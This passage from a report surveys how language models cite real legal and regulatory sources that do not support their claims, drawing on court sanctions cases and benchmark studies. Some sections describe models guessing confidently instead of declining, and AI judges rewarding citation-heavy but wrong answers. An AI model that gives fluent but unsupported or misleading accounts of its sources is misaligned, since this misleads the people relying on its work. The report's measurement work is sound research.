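Courts have begun to award fees to lawyers who find such errors in their opponents' filings. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes *Support Community v. MPH International*, in which a California federal court awarded the plaintiff's lawyer reasonable fees for work on the defendant's defective citations. The court let the defendant withdraw its motion and refile it without the false citations, but did not let it substitute new authorities. The refusal of fees in *Noland* also gives lawyers a reason to check their opponents' citations. If these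 rulings lead more lawyers to do so, the number of recorded errors will rise even if the number of actual errors does not.

Nearly all of these disputes are about court opinions. The case that comes closest to involving regulatory text is *In re Jackson Hospital & Clinic*, a bankruptcy case in Alabama. According to National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours*, the judge denied a motion by a lawyer from one of the largest US firms, noting that neither the cases nor the regulations she cited supported her assertions. The lawyer then asked the court to reconsider, in a filing with even more false citations. The court withdrew her permission to appear in the case, and her firm paid more than $55,000 towards the other side's fees. The account does not identify the regulations or compare them with the claims, but it does confirm that a writer can misreport a regulation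 in a formal document in the same way as a case.

### Reports that no opponent reads

In 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review that it had commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000. The review examined the system that applies penalties to people who receive unemployment benefits. It discussed *Amato v Commonwealth*, a real Federal Court case about an unlawful scheme for recovering welfare debts, and attributed to the judge a quotation that she had not written.

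Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on health and welfare law, found the errors and alerted the press. He said he first noticed a nonexistent book credited to a colleague at his university, on a subject outside her field. The department published a revised version in October 2025. Deloitte had removed the words attributed to the judge and the invented references, and disclosed that it had used a generative AI model. Deloitte also agreed to repay part of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

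Among that report's errors, only the treatment of *Amato* is relevant here, because the nonexistent works are fabricated citations. Rudge thought it the more serious problem because it misstated the law to the government that had paid for the advice. An invented book led him to it. In the Illinois litigation, an invented case also led the plaintiffs' lawyers to the fourteen misreported ones. A fabricated citation can make readers suspicious of the whole document, so unsupported citations may be less likely to be found in a policy paper whose sources are all real.

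Deloitte's report was also unusually likely to be corrected, because the department put it online, the subject was politically sensitive, and a specialist with the right knowledge happened to read it. An internal bank policy or compliance memo might have none of these advantages. Some banks misread even SR 11-7, a public document, for years before the OCC corrected them in 2025.

### What the largest database counts

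Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who studies law and AI, has kept a public database of AI errors in legal proceedings since April 2025. It covers only cases in which a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material an AI had made up. It therefore excludes the Deloitte report and any brief whose errors the parties settled among themselves.

Mondaq reports that, as of June 2, 2026, nearly 600 entries in the database involved lawyers. Of those, more than 460 had led to professional sanctions and fewer than 15 were marked as merely alleged. It also reports that most of the errors in the database came from people representing themselves, and that new entries averaged five a day in February 2026. These totals include invented cases, false quotations and misreported holdings, so they should not be cited as a count of unsupported citations.

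Even a full breakdown by type would depend on the courts' own definitions, and some of those definitions leave out unsupported citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reproduces part of a New York ruling, *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, in which the judge defined "fabricated" citations. He included cases that nobody could locate by name, as well as citations that both led somewhere other than the named case and had nothing to do with the proposition. He excluded cases on the right topic whose holding the lawyer had "completely mischaracterized", although he called such citations grossly misleading and perhaps deserving of sanctions.

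*Perconti* would probably not have counted under that definition, since it is a real case on a related subject. The "fictitious authority" in *Fivehouse*, however, consisted of real opinions. Two judges could therefore describe identical briefs differently, leaving different records for a database to collect.

### Errors that leave no record

An unsupported citation reaches a database of this kind only if the judge learns of it, thinks it worth a written ruling, and connects it with AI. Either someone reads the cited source and tells the court, or the judge finds the error without help. The lawyer in *Fivehouse* nearly prevented the judge from connecting the error with AI. If the judge had accepted his story about an unfinished draft, the public record would have shown a filing mistake.

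These steps probably distort the mix of errors as well as their number. A false quotation is quicker to find than a false paraphrase, and Lifetime Well's lawyers flagged a quotation. If other opponents behave the same way, recorded cases will overstate the proportion of false quotations and understate the proportion of unsupported paraphrases. The correction in *Leiske* turned false quotations into unsupported paraphrases, which became public only because the defendants compared the brief with the opinions a second time.

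The judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina wrote at the end of his order in *Fivehouse* that some judges lack the time to verify every citation, and some clients cannot afford to have a lawyer read every case the other side cites. He warned that a decision based on false authority could deny the losing party a fair process. Judges can introduce such errors too. Brinsa reports that a New York bill would treat a judge's reckless use of false authority, including materially false descriptions of real decisions, as misconduct.

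Case reports also cannot show how often the error occurs, because they do not record how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI, how many citations those briefs contained, or how many of the citations anyone read. Sixty new entries in a month could mean that more lawyers are using AI carelessly, that more opponents are checking, or that courts are more willing to publish what they find. The cases are good evidence that the error occurs in the work of experienced professionals and can survive a review.

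The gap between actual and documented errors is likely to be wider for regulatory documents than for court filings. Court filings are mostly public, an opponent usually has a motive to read them, and a judge can demand an explanation under oath. A compliance memo that misstates an SR letter may have only one reader outside the team that wrote it, perhaps a manager with no reason to doubt the citation. The scarcity of documented cases involving supervisory letters is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare.

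## How often real citations fail to support the claim

Unlike court records, tests of language models can show how often the error occurs, because researchers choose the questions, collect every answer, and check each citation against its source or an answer key. The error rate ranges from almost no citations in answers about the GDPR to about half of the claims in research answers by a model with web search. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers asked and how they counted errors.

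### Article numbers in two data protection laws

Alrajeh's test, which produced the 72-hour example, is the most direct measurement on regulatory text. It has 60 questions on the GDPR and 60 on the Saudi law, each in Arabic and English. For each law, 24 questions ask which article governs a subject, such as sending personal data abroad. Another 18 ask whether a named article governs a certain subject, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. The last 18 are trick questions whose correct answer is that no such article exists.

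In July 2026, Alrajeh put these questions to free versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Limits on free use cut the planned 720 responses to 372, only 55 of them from Gemini. A program scored the responses against an answer key that Alrajeh compiled from the official texts.

| Model | GDPR, right article on direct questions | Saudi law, right article on direct questions | GDPR, wrong citations on all questions | Saudi law, wrong citations on all questions |
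|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 100% | 13% | 2% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 7% | 8% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40% | 0% | 42% |

Alrajeh attributes the gap between the two laws to training data, since the web contains far more text about the GDPR. That is plausible, but the test did not examine the models' training data. The language of the question made no consistent difference. Nemotron was slightly more accurate in English and GPT-OSS in Arabic.

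The traps were not the main cause of the errors, since the models also gave a wrong citation in 60–77% of responses to direct questions about the Saudi law, which do have a right answer. Alrajeh describes the 67% rate on the deadline questions as the highest in the study, although the range for the direct questions reaches 77%.

The models' stated confidence was of little help in identifying wrong citations. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was at least 0.8 for 91% of the wrong citations. The average was 0.91 for wrong citations and 0.95 for correct responses. A cut-off high enough to exclude most of the wrong citations would also exclude many correct responses.

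Models were also unreliable when asked to confirm an article number. They confirmed the article's subject in 19% of 52 responses when the question gave the wrong subject, and in only 58% of responses when it gave the right one.

Most of the wrong citations in Alrajeh's study were probably to real articles. The published rates don't give the exact share because they combine three categories: article numbers that do not exist, existing articles that are the wrong ones, and the repealed Article 32. Of the 90 wrong citations, 82 were to the Saudi law, and the models rarely cited an article number that law doesn't have. They wrongly cited Article 13, on the duty to inform people, 12 times and Article 7, on consent, 10 times, and a check that the article exists would pass all 22 citations.

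Supervisory letters could resemble either law. SR 11-7 accumulated fifteen years of commentary, so a model may reproduce its contents fairly well from memory. SR 26-2 is more like the Saudi law, and a model whose training ended before April 2026 cannot have seen it. Asked about current Federal Reserve guidance, such a model could give a fluent answer about the old letter.

### Tests on financial rules and the EU AI Act

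Other researchers have tested models on financial regulation and on the EU's AI Act, but the scores do not directly measure how often a citation supports the claim.

The closest study on this question is *FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It collected 2,138 questions from firms about EU financial rules, which the European Banking Authority and the European Securities and Markets Authority had officially answered. The researchers trained versions of a small model, Llama 3.2, by four different methods and tested them on 100 questions held back from training. Three AI judges rated each answer for accuracy, completeness, relevance and citation quality. Separately, a program compared the provisions cited in each answer with those cited in the official answer.

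The version of the model trained only to imitate good answers got the highest rating from the AI judges but the lowest citation score from the program. It wrote longer answers with three times as many citations, most of them unsupported. The judges had apparently treated the number of citations as evidence of good sourcing. The program's score is also imperfect, because it may penalise a citation that supports the claim but that the regulator left out.

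*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports a regulatory consultancy's test of eight assistants on 110 questions about the AI Act. Five were specialist products or research systems, and three were general-purpose baselines. Only two of the five consistently beat the baselines.

Each assistant returned its answer and its list of references separately, and a program counted how many of the articles in the answer key were on the list. One question is about a contractor that runs a region's gas supply and adapts a vendor's AI system under its own brand, and its answer key lists six references. An assistant that listed all six would get full marks for finding references even if it described one of the articles wrongly. It might lose marks for an incorrect answer, but the scoring does not link individual statements to individual articles.

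Virgolin and colleagues graded answers against the law as it stood on May 1, 2026. Amendments came into force on July 27, and the evaluations continued until about mid-August, so an assistant that looked up the current text after the amendments could have lost marks for an up-to-date answer.

A third group worked with the rulebooks of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own regulator. Their paper, *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026), scores answers with an existing measure called RePASs. The formula is (E − C + O + 1) / 3, where E is how well the rulebook passages support the answer, C is how far the answer contradicts them, and O is the share of the passages' obligations that the answer covers.

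The researchers ran one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the relevant passages and again without any. The totals were almost identical:

- With passages, (0.894 − 0.189 + 0.301 + 1) / 3 = 0.669, or 0.668 as published from unrounded figures.
- Without passages, (0.883 − 0.081 + 0.169 + 1) / 3 = 0.657.

The answers written without passages cited nothing and misstated obligations. They covered far fewer of the obligations, but they were also vaguer and so contradicted the rulebook less often, which offset most of the loss in score. Deußer and colleagues conclude that the measure alone cannot show whether an answer is grounded in the rules. A vendor's high "answer quality" score on regulatory questions is therefore weak evidence about its citations unless the vendor also explains its scoring.

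### Biomedical citations that exist but do not support

Biomedical researchers have measured the error more directly. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) collected the citations three models produced while using search tools to answer unsolved research questions. The models were GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, which users can download and run themselves.

In one answer, a model stated that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic disease and gave an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial in its text, but the identifier belongs to a real study of eye disease that never mentions a vaccine. PubMed identifiers are plain numbers, like those of SR letters, so a wrong one can easily lead to another real paper.

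Of 4,863 citations, about 35, or 0.7%, had identifiers that did not exist. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because it treated temporary connection failures as missing papers. An AI judge, GLM-5.1, then compared the claims with the titles and abstracts of the real papers cited for them.

| Verdict of the first judge | Share | Citations out of 4,649 |
|---|---|---|
| The paper supports the claim | 37.4% | about 1,739 |
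| The paper partly supports it | 46.7% | about 2,171 |
| Wrong paper (does not support it) | 15.9% | about 739 |

All 4,649 of these citations pass an existence check. A second judge, Opus-4.7, found that 10.6% of a slightly larger set of 4,745 citations pointed to the wrong paper, a rate that would be about 493 of the 4,649. So roughly 490 to 740 of the citations that pass the check point to the wrong paper. The first judge's figures imply that about 2,910 citations, or 63% of the total, do not fully support the claim.

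That last number is much less certain than the others. At one point, Jeong gives the partial share as 28.1%, which would lower the failures to 44%, although the figures for the individual models do add up to 46.7%. An abstract can also omit details found in the paper, so some "partly supported" citations may be fully supported by text the judge did not have. The wrong-paper rate seems less sensitive to this, since it was 16.1% when Jeong had the judge reassess 149 citations with the full papers.

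The average also combines models with very different wrong-paper rates. DeepSeek-V4 produced 72% of the citations and had a rate of 13.1%, compared with 20.2% for Qwen3.6. GLM-5.1 had the highest rate, 56.7%, but from only 97 citations. Weighting the three models equally gives an average of 30%.

Jeong also had a model write reference answers to help draft the scoring criteria. Nearly all of the papers cited in those answers exist, but about 74% of the roughly 360 citations did not support their claims, so Jeong declined to use the answers as an answer key. Anyone who has a language model write the expected answers for a test of regulatory questions faces the same risk.

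### What web search does and does not fix

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured how web search affects both kinds of failure. They wrote 950 opening questions on legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and computer code, and tested the models on a sample of them. For the first three subjects, they told the models to cite a source for every factual claim, and each conversation continued for two more questions. An AI judge then looked up the sources, including full PDFs, and decided for each claim whether the reference was real and correct in its details, and whether the source supported the claim.

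One failed claim was about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions for testing models. The model cited the right paper but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the questions were meant to have answers that do not change over time.

The researchers published the two failure rates separately for questions about academic research. A claim fails overall if its reference is incorrect or does not support it, so subtracting the reference failures from the total failures leaves the claims whose reference is correct but does not support them.

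| Model | Bad reference | Either failure | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking mode | 28.1% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| The same with web search | 6.4% | 52.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| The same with web search | 7.0% | 29.6% | 22.6% |

Web search removed more than three-quarters of the bad references for both models. It also halved the share of claims that had a correct reference but were not supported by it for Opus 4.5, but barely changed that share for GPT-5.2. A bank that gave GPT-5.2 web access and checked only that the cited documents exist would find far fewer bad references, but unsupported citations would be about as common as before.

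Fan and colleagues offer two reasons. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. Opus also cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT cited research papers more often, so some of Opus's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to summarise. Both matter for SR 26-2, because its guidance is in a separate attachment and law firms' summaries of it are easy to find.

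Of the subjects tested, medical guidelines are probably the most similar to supervisory letters, since both are official documents that advise professionals on good practice. With web search, 48.8% of GPT-5.2's claims about guidelines and 29.2% of Opus's failed, either because the reference was bad or because it did not support the claim. For legal cases the rates were 35.6% and 33.0%, and GPT-5.2 did no better with search than without it.

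These rates are high partly because the researchers wanted questions that current models would find difficult, and half of the research questions came from papers with few citations. Both models in the table date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better, since more capable models within the same family generally failed less often. Two postgraduates checked the judge on about 120 research claims. Its verdicts matched theirs 97% of the time on whether references were correct and 88% of the time on whether they supported the claims, so the support figures are less precise.

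### The earlier Stanford studies

Two widely cited studies from Stanford University tested systems that are now more than two years old. The first used SourceCheckup, a program that splits an answer to a medical question into separate statements and checks each against the sources provided. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), written by the researchers, reports results for five models on 1,200 questions. GPT-4 with retrieval did best, but about 30% of its statements had no support in any source it gave, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. Gemini Pro's sources fully supported as few as 10% of its responses.

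Some unsupported citations would be hard to notice without reading the source. GPT-4 recommended an initial shock of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction, but the source it cited covered only biphasic devices, which send current in both. Someone writing a bank policy could make a similar mistake by applying a sentence about validating one kind of model to another kind.

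The second study, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), tested AI products for legal research after some providers had advertised citations free of hallucinations. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model. The range doesn't separate invented authorities from real ones that the tools misreported, so it doesn't measure how often real citations fail to support the claim.

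Newer work extends both studies without repeating them. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from the Stanford legal study but put them to general-purpose models, so their results do not show how the commercial tools have changed. Onweller and colleagues, as cited by Rakhmasari and colleagues, found that 39–77% of frontier models' cited claims were correct and that adding retrieval did not close the gap. The 2024 percentages describe products as they were then, but the newer measurements give no reason to think the problem has gone away.

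### Why the rates differ

| Study | Systems | What the percentage counts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alrajeh | Three free models, from memory | Responses with a wrong article | 0–8% for the GDPR, 38–53% for the Saudi law |
| Jeong | Three downloadable models with search tools | Real citations that point to the wrong paper | 15.9% or 10.6% |
| Fan and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 with web search | Research claims that the cited source does not fully support | 51.6% and 29.5% |
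| Stanford HAI | GPT-4 with retrieval | Statements that no source in the answer supports | About 30% |
| Magesh and Surani | Three legal research tools | How often the tool hallucinated | 17–33% |

The error rate is higher for whole answers than for single statements because an answer counts as flawed if even one of its statements is. If each citation in a memo independently had a 15.9% chance of pointing to the wrong source, a memo with ten citations would have an 82% chance of containing at least one wrong citation. At 10.6%, the chance would be 67%. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower both figures. In the SourceCheckup results, 30% of statements were unsupported, but only about half of the responses were affected. Independent errors would affect that many responses even if each response had just two statements.

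SourceCheckup also leniently counted a statement as supported if any source in the same answer supported it. A statement about one medicine could pass even if the footnote beside it led to a paper on another. That would still be a failure in a regulatory memo, where a reader follows each citation separately.

Jeong counted partly supported claims separately, while Fan and colleagues counted them as failures. Counting Jeong's partly supported claims as failures raises the failure rate from 15.9% to 63%, a bigger change than the choice of judge makes. Claims about rules need the stricter treatment, as shown by the claim about validation before use, which left out "generally". For legal claims, Fan and colleagues instructed their judge to reject any paraphrase that adds certainty.

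The models in Alrajeh's study could not search for sources, while the other studies in the table include systems that could. Fan and colleagues found that search mostly affects whether a reference is real, so two studies can report similar existence rates and very different support rates. Existence rates also vary by field. Jeong contrasts the 0.7% rate of invented identifiers in biomedicine with a study of mathematical writing in which about 54% of references were fabricated.

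Jeong's two AI judges disagreed by about five percentage points on the overall rate, and people without medical expertise who checked a sample flagged fewer wrong papers than the judges did. One of the judges, GLM-5.1, was also one of the models tested, but it doesn't seem to have favoured itself, since it gave its own citations the worst rating. SourceCheckup reported that GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other. This is reassuring about GPT-4 as a judge, but it also means that experts reading the same source can reach different verdicts.

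The choice of questions matters at least as much as any of these. Jeong used unsolved problems and Alrajeh included deliberate traps. None of these percentages estimates how often a compliance team would get a bad citation in ordinary work.

### What remains unmeasured for supervisory letters

None of these studies tests supervisory letters, so they provide no figure for how often a model cites SR 26-2 for something it does not contain. Applying the 15.9% from biomedicine or the 30% from a 2024 medical test to supervisory letters would be unsupported.

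Which of the two failures is more common is more likely to hold for regulatory documents than the exact percentages are. In Jeong's audit, wrong-paper citations outnumbered nonexistent ones by about twenty to one on the first judge's count. In the research answers written with web search, unsupported claims outnumbered bad references by about eight to one for GPT-5.2 and four to one for Opus 4.5. A system with web access can easily find an SR letter, so unsupported citations are probably the more common failure for SR letters too.

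The studies rarely measure some errors that matter for regulatory documents. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose, which includes being current and authoritative. For a supervisory letter, the third question covers whether the letter is still in force and whether it binds anyone. Among these studies, only Alrajeh's test with a repealed article directly checks status, and it produced four responses. None of the studies reports how often a model presents guidance as a binding requirement.

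A bank could measure, at modest cost, how often its own model's citations fail to support the claim. It would ask the model the questions that staff actually ask about SR letters, with the same access to documents that staff have, and have someone who knows the guidance check each cited passage against the claim. If the true failure rate were near 15%, a random sample of about 200 citations would estimate it to within about five percentage points.

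## Why language models do this, and what reduces it

Unsupported citations have different causes depending on whether the model has the document's text, so a remedy that works in one case may do little in the other. A model that answers from memory may never have learned the document's contents. A model with retrieval usually has at least some of the text, but can still attribute a claim to the wrong part of it.

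### Writing about a document from memory

For fifteen years, banks, law firms and consultancies wrote "SR 11-7" when they discussed model risk, often without quoting the letter. A language model trained on their text has probably seen the letter's number far more often than any particular sentence in its attachment. If a user asks what the letter requires on validation, the language model can easily produce the right number. But if it cannot reproduce the real passage, it will most likely attribute to the letter language that guidance of this kind usually contains, such as a duty on the bank or a yearly deadline.

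This explanation is an inference from how models learn, and the evidence for it is indirect. In Alrajeh's test, models did well on the much-discussed GDPR, but on the Saudi law they often gave a plausible but wrong article number.

Web links show a similar pattern. Varga (2026), in *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o about 100 Hungarian companies, without web access, and requested a link or document number each time. Of the 946 links and identifiers that failed a check, 648 pointed to a web domain that responded. For 478 of these, the site returned a "page not found" error, and just over half of those were on the sites of four Hungarian public bodies, such as the central bank and the data protection authority. The models could produce a public body's domain, which is the same in every link to its site, but not the rest of the link, which differs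 for each decision. Varga searched the web for 73 of the failed regulatory links and found none, so the models more likely invented them, though some of the pages may have existed once and moved.

Varga also found that links about large, well-known companies failed more often than links about small ones (52.7% against 37.9%). This seems to conflict with the GDPR result, where familiarity helped. A possible explanation is that a familiar name prompts the model to attempt a citation, but only familiar text helps it get the citation right. Links about companies with an English Wikipedia article failed less often after allowing for company size, which fits this explanation, but the statistical model accounted for very little of the variation. If the same holds for supervisory letters, the riskiest are those that people often mention but rarely quote.

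Some errors from memory come from false claims in the training data. Banks believed for years that SR 11-7 required annual validation, and a language model trained on documents that repeated this belief could reproduce it. Telling the model not to guess would not help, because it would be repeating an error it had learned.

### Why a model guesses instead of declining

Gaps in a model's memory would do little harm if its answers disclosed them. Kalai and colleagues argue that training and grading reward guessing over answering "I don't know". Suppose a test gives one point for the right article number and nothing for a wrong number or a blank. A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Developers who compare versions of a model by these scores will tend to keep the version that guesses.

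If a wrong answer loses *p* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than *p* / (1 + *p*). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

This is a convincing account of why models answer at all, but it has limits. 

A penalty helps only if the model can distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones. In Alrajeh's test, the models' stated confidence was almost as high for wrong citations as for correct responses. The test did not measure the models' internal probabilities, which may be more informative.

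Developers can also train models to cite more sparingly than the argument might suggest. In Varga's test, GPT-4o gave at least one link in 30% of its answers about large companies and 14% of those about small ones, while Claude did so in 86% and 74%. Giving fewer links reduced the number of bad ones, but 22% of GPT-4o's links still failed, compared with 48% of Claude's.

The argument also does little to explain errors that a model makes when it has been given the text. In that case the model could have checked the answer, so ignorance is not the main problem.

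### Do compliance questions draw more fabrication?

Varga reports that 56.77% of links failed for questions about regulatory compliance, compared with 37.59% for factual questions. Varga asked both models the same seven questions, one per category, about every company.

| What the question asked for | Links given | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory proceedings, fines or obligations | 606 | 56.77% |
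| AI Act compliance documents or an AI ethics policy | 113 | 53.10% |
| GDPR data-handling policies | 279 | 53.05% |
| A sustainability report | 274 | 46.35% |
| Company registration details (the "factual" question) | 290 | 37.59% |
| ISO certifications | 300 | 35.33% |
| Results of data protection or cybersecurity audits | 200 | 26.00% |

The headline figures therefore compare only two questions, and the rest of the table shows no consistent effect of compliance language. Certifications and audits are also compliance topics, but links about certifications failed about as often as those about company registration, and links about audits failed less often.

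The measurement has other weaknesses. A program counted any link that did not load normally as fabricated, including 170 where the site refused the request, rejected it as malformed or had a server fault. Some of those pages may exist. Claude supplied 91% of the links, so the results mostly describe one model. Several links often came from one answer, but the statistical tests treated each link as independent, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.

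Varga proposes five reasons why regulatory wording would increase fabrication. One is that regulatory documents follow such a regular pattern that the model supplies a decision number and link to complete it. Another is that a question about compliance implies that a record must exist. A third is that human raters reward specific, authoritative answers during training. The last two are that a compliance answer is of little use without evidence, and that fluent regulatory language naturally sounds confident. All five are plausible, but the experiment did not test any of them.

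A simpler possible explanation is that every company has registration details, but many may never have faced a fine or an investigation, so the question about those may have no answer. The audit question counts against this explanation too, because it had the lowest failure rate even though companies seldom publish audit results. A better test would ask for the same real document in both regulatory and neutral wording, with several versions of each.

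Even if this result were sound, it would cover only fabricated citations. Varga counted a link as real if it opened, without comparing its contents with the claim. The 56.77% figure is therefore no evidence of how often a model misreports a real supervisory letter.

### How the error survives retrieval

Retrieval can fetch the wrong passage, as when a search returns SR 26-2's definition of a model without the footnote on generative AI. The language model may then describe the passage accurately and still give a wrong answer.

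This is a particular problem where rules depend on other rules. In *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, Ju and Lee (2026) tested retrieval on 12 Korean documents, ranging from statutes to a practitioner's manual and mostly about government research funding. An AI model had expanded 56 official questions and answers into the 231 questions used in the test. A standard search that ranks passages by meaning and then re-ranks the best ones found 57.9% of the relevant articles in its top ten results, but found the complete set for only 39% of questions. Ju and Lee's method found the complete set for 45.9% of questions overall, but for only 10.5% of the hardest ones, which combined conditions with links between documents.

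The same methods found at least 90% of the relevant passages for questions about HIPAA, the US health privacy rules. Ju and Lee attribute the difference to HIPAA's flatter structure. SR 26-2 is short and mostly self-contained, so a question about its wording should be more like the HIPAA case. A question about whether a bank "must" do something is harder, because the answer may also depend on the rule about supervisory guidance.

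In another test, Ju and Lee gave the model all the right articles along with closely related ones. An ordinary system's citation precision, the share of its cited articles that were in the answer key, was 82.3%. Better search alone would not have removed the remaining errors, because the model already had the right articles.

A second kind of failure occurs when a claim draws on two passages and the model cites only one. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) studied this using only questions that a model had answered correctly. In its example, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A reader needs both documents to verify the answer, so a model that cites only the second gives a correct answer with incomplete evidence.

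One study tested 18 models on four sets of questions, with about 20 documents supplied for each question. When one document was enough, all but the smallest models cited it at least 95% of the time. Every model did worse on the two sets that required several documents. GPT-5.2 cited 87.0% of the necessary documents on one and 93.8% on the other, while Llama 3.3 70B cited 49.1% and 61.4%. Models usually cited the document that contained the final answer and missed the ones that led to it.

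The Saudi breach deadline is the same kind of case, since a model that has both the law and its Implementing Regulation could combine them into one correct sentence but cite only the law.

### Citations added to an answer from memory

The third possibility is that the model answers from memory and then finds a document to cite. Some systems are designed to work in this order. Others receive the documents first and write the answer and its citations together, but the answer may still come from memory.

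*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls a citation "faithful" if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document influenced what the model wrote. The third condition is hard to test because a faithful citation can look identical to one the model added after writing the claim.

Their experiment used Command-R+, a model trained to answer from supplied documents and cite them, on questions that Wikipedia can answer. It worked as follows:

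1. The model answered a question from five passages and cited them. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered Carl Weathers.
2. The researchers took the short phrase to which the model had attached a citation, here "Carl Weathers", and added it to the end of an unrelated passage, such as one about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. They gave the model the question again, with the altered passage among its documents.
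4. If the model repeated its answer, they recorded whether it now cited the altered passage too.

The Nixon passage gives no information about who acted in *Rocky*, but the model cited it. The model cited 12% of the altered passages that came from random documents, 57% of those it had judged relevant to the question but had not cited, and 55% of those it had cited for something else.

The results suggest that the model's citations often came from matching words, especially in passages on the right subject. This would happen easily with a supervisory letter. For example, a model that has learned the annual review provision in SR 11-7 could match it to "periodically reviewing" in SR 26-2 and cite the new letter for the old provision.

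The paper's summary states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment does not support so strong a claim. The 57% is a share of passages that the researchers altered to mislead the model, and it covers only cases where the original answer reappeared. They discarded about a third of the cases because the answer had changed. They also tested only one model and could not directly observe whether an answer came from memory. When they supplied only the altered passage, the model still produced the original phrase in 14–21% of cases, so the added words may sometimes have acted as a hint.

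Language models can cite better when their training data already contained the relevant information. Buchmann and Gurevych expected the reverse, but found this improvement on one set of multi-document questions. On two simpler sets, the effect varied by model. Knowing the answer may help a model recognise the passage that contains it.

### Training on corrupted regulatory answers

If models cite the wrong provision because they have never learned to avoid it, showing them such mistakes should help. Rakhmasari and colleagues tried this in the study of EU financial rules. They built 359 pairs of better and worse answers and put errors into the worse ones, such as the right article number with the wrong law, the wrong article of the right law, or an invented regulation or exemption.

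None of the four main training methods improved citations. The untrained model scored 0.245 on the program's comparison with the official citations, where 1 is perfect, and the trained versions scored between 0.181 and 0.229. Another version, trained only on examples with the wrong law, scored 0.251, but with 100 test questions that difference is too small to mean much.

The most likely reason is that training taught the model what a good answer looks like without teaching it what the law says. The questions named the relevant law but did not include its text, and the model was small. Some of the damaged examples may also have been too easy. One cited a regulation from 2039, which a model could learn to reject without learning anything about real provisions.

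In one example, the question was whether a payment rule on customer authentication applies when a credit line covers the payer's funds. The official answer is yes. The version of the model trained to imitate good answers wrote 415 words with seven citations, misstated the rule and recommended consulting the regulator. Another version answered correctly in 24 words with one citation. The AI judges gave the longer answer a higher mark for citation quality. Training a model on those marks would reward the error, much as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument.

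### Tying each claim to a rule

Ju and Lee's system, RefWalk, makes the model name a source before it writes a claim. The model fills in a form that lists the retrieved rules and puts each claim under the rule it comes from. Ju and Lee compared this with ordinary prose that used the same retrieved articles.

| Model | Format | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Ordinary prose | 40.0% | 51.1% |
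| Qwen3.5-4B | Claims listed by rule | 57.1% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Ordinary prose | 57.0% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Claims listed by rule | 68.0% | 53.6% |

Both models cited fewer wrong articles, but their recall, the share of articles in the answer key that they cited, also fell. Ju and Lee accept that tradeoff because they consider a false legal citation more dangerous than a missing one. That seems reasonable for a draft that an expert will complete, but less so for a compliance memo, where a missing exception can reverse the answer.

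Since the documents were the same in both formats, the gain in precision is good evidence that some wrong citations arise while the model is writing. It is weaker evidence that the form makes cited articles more likely to support the claims, because a citation counts as correct if the article is in the answer key, even if the claim listed under it misstates the article. With the form, only 43.2% of the larger model's claims matched the reference answer, compared with 36.1% in ordinary prose, counting partial matches as half. Some of the unmatched claims may be true but absent from the reference answer.

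Buchmann and Gurevych changed how the system chose citations, but not how it wrote the text. They combined the model's own citations with a search engine's ranking and a measure of which documents the model drew on internally as it wrote. Across six models, the combination improved citation scores by at least 5% on average over the model's own citations. This suggests that models process some information about their sources that does not appear in their written citations.

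### Auditing claims before release

A third approach is to have a second model check each claim before the user sees it. In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for legal questions. One copy of a model drafts the answer in a fixed format, and another copy compares each claim with its cited passage. The second copy is given the draft and the retrieved passages, but not the first copy's reasoning.

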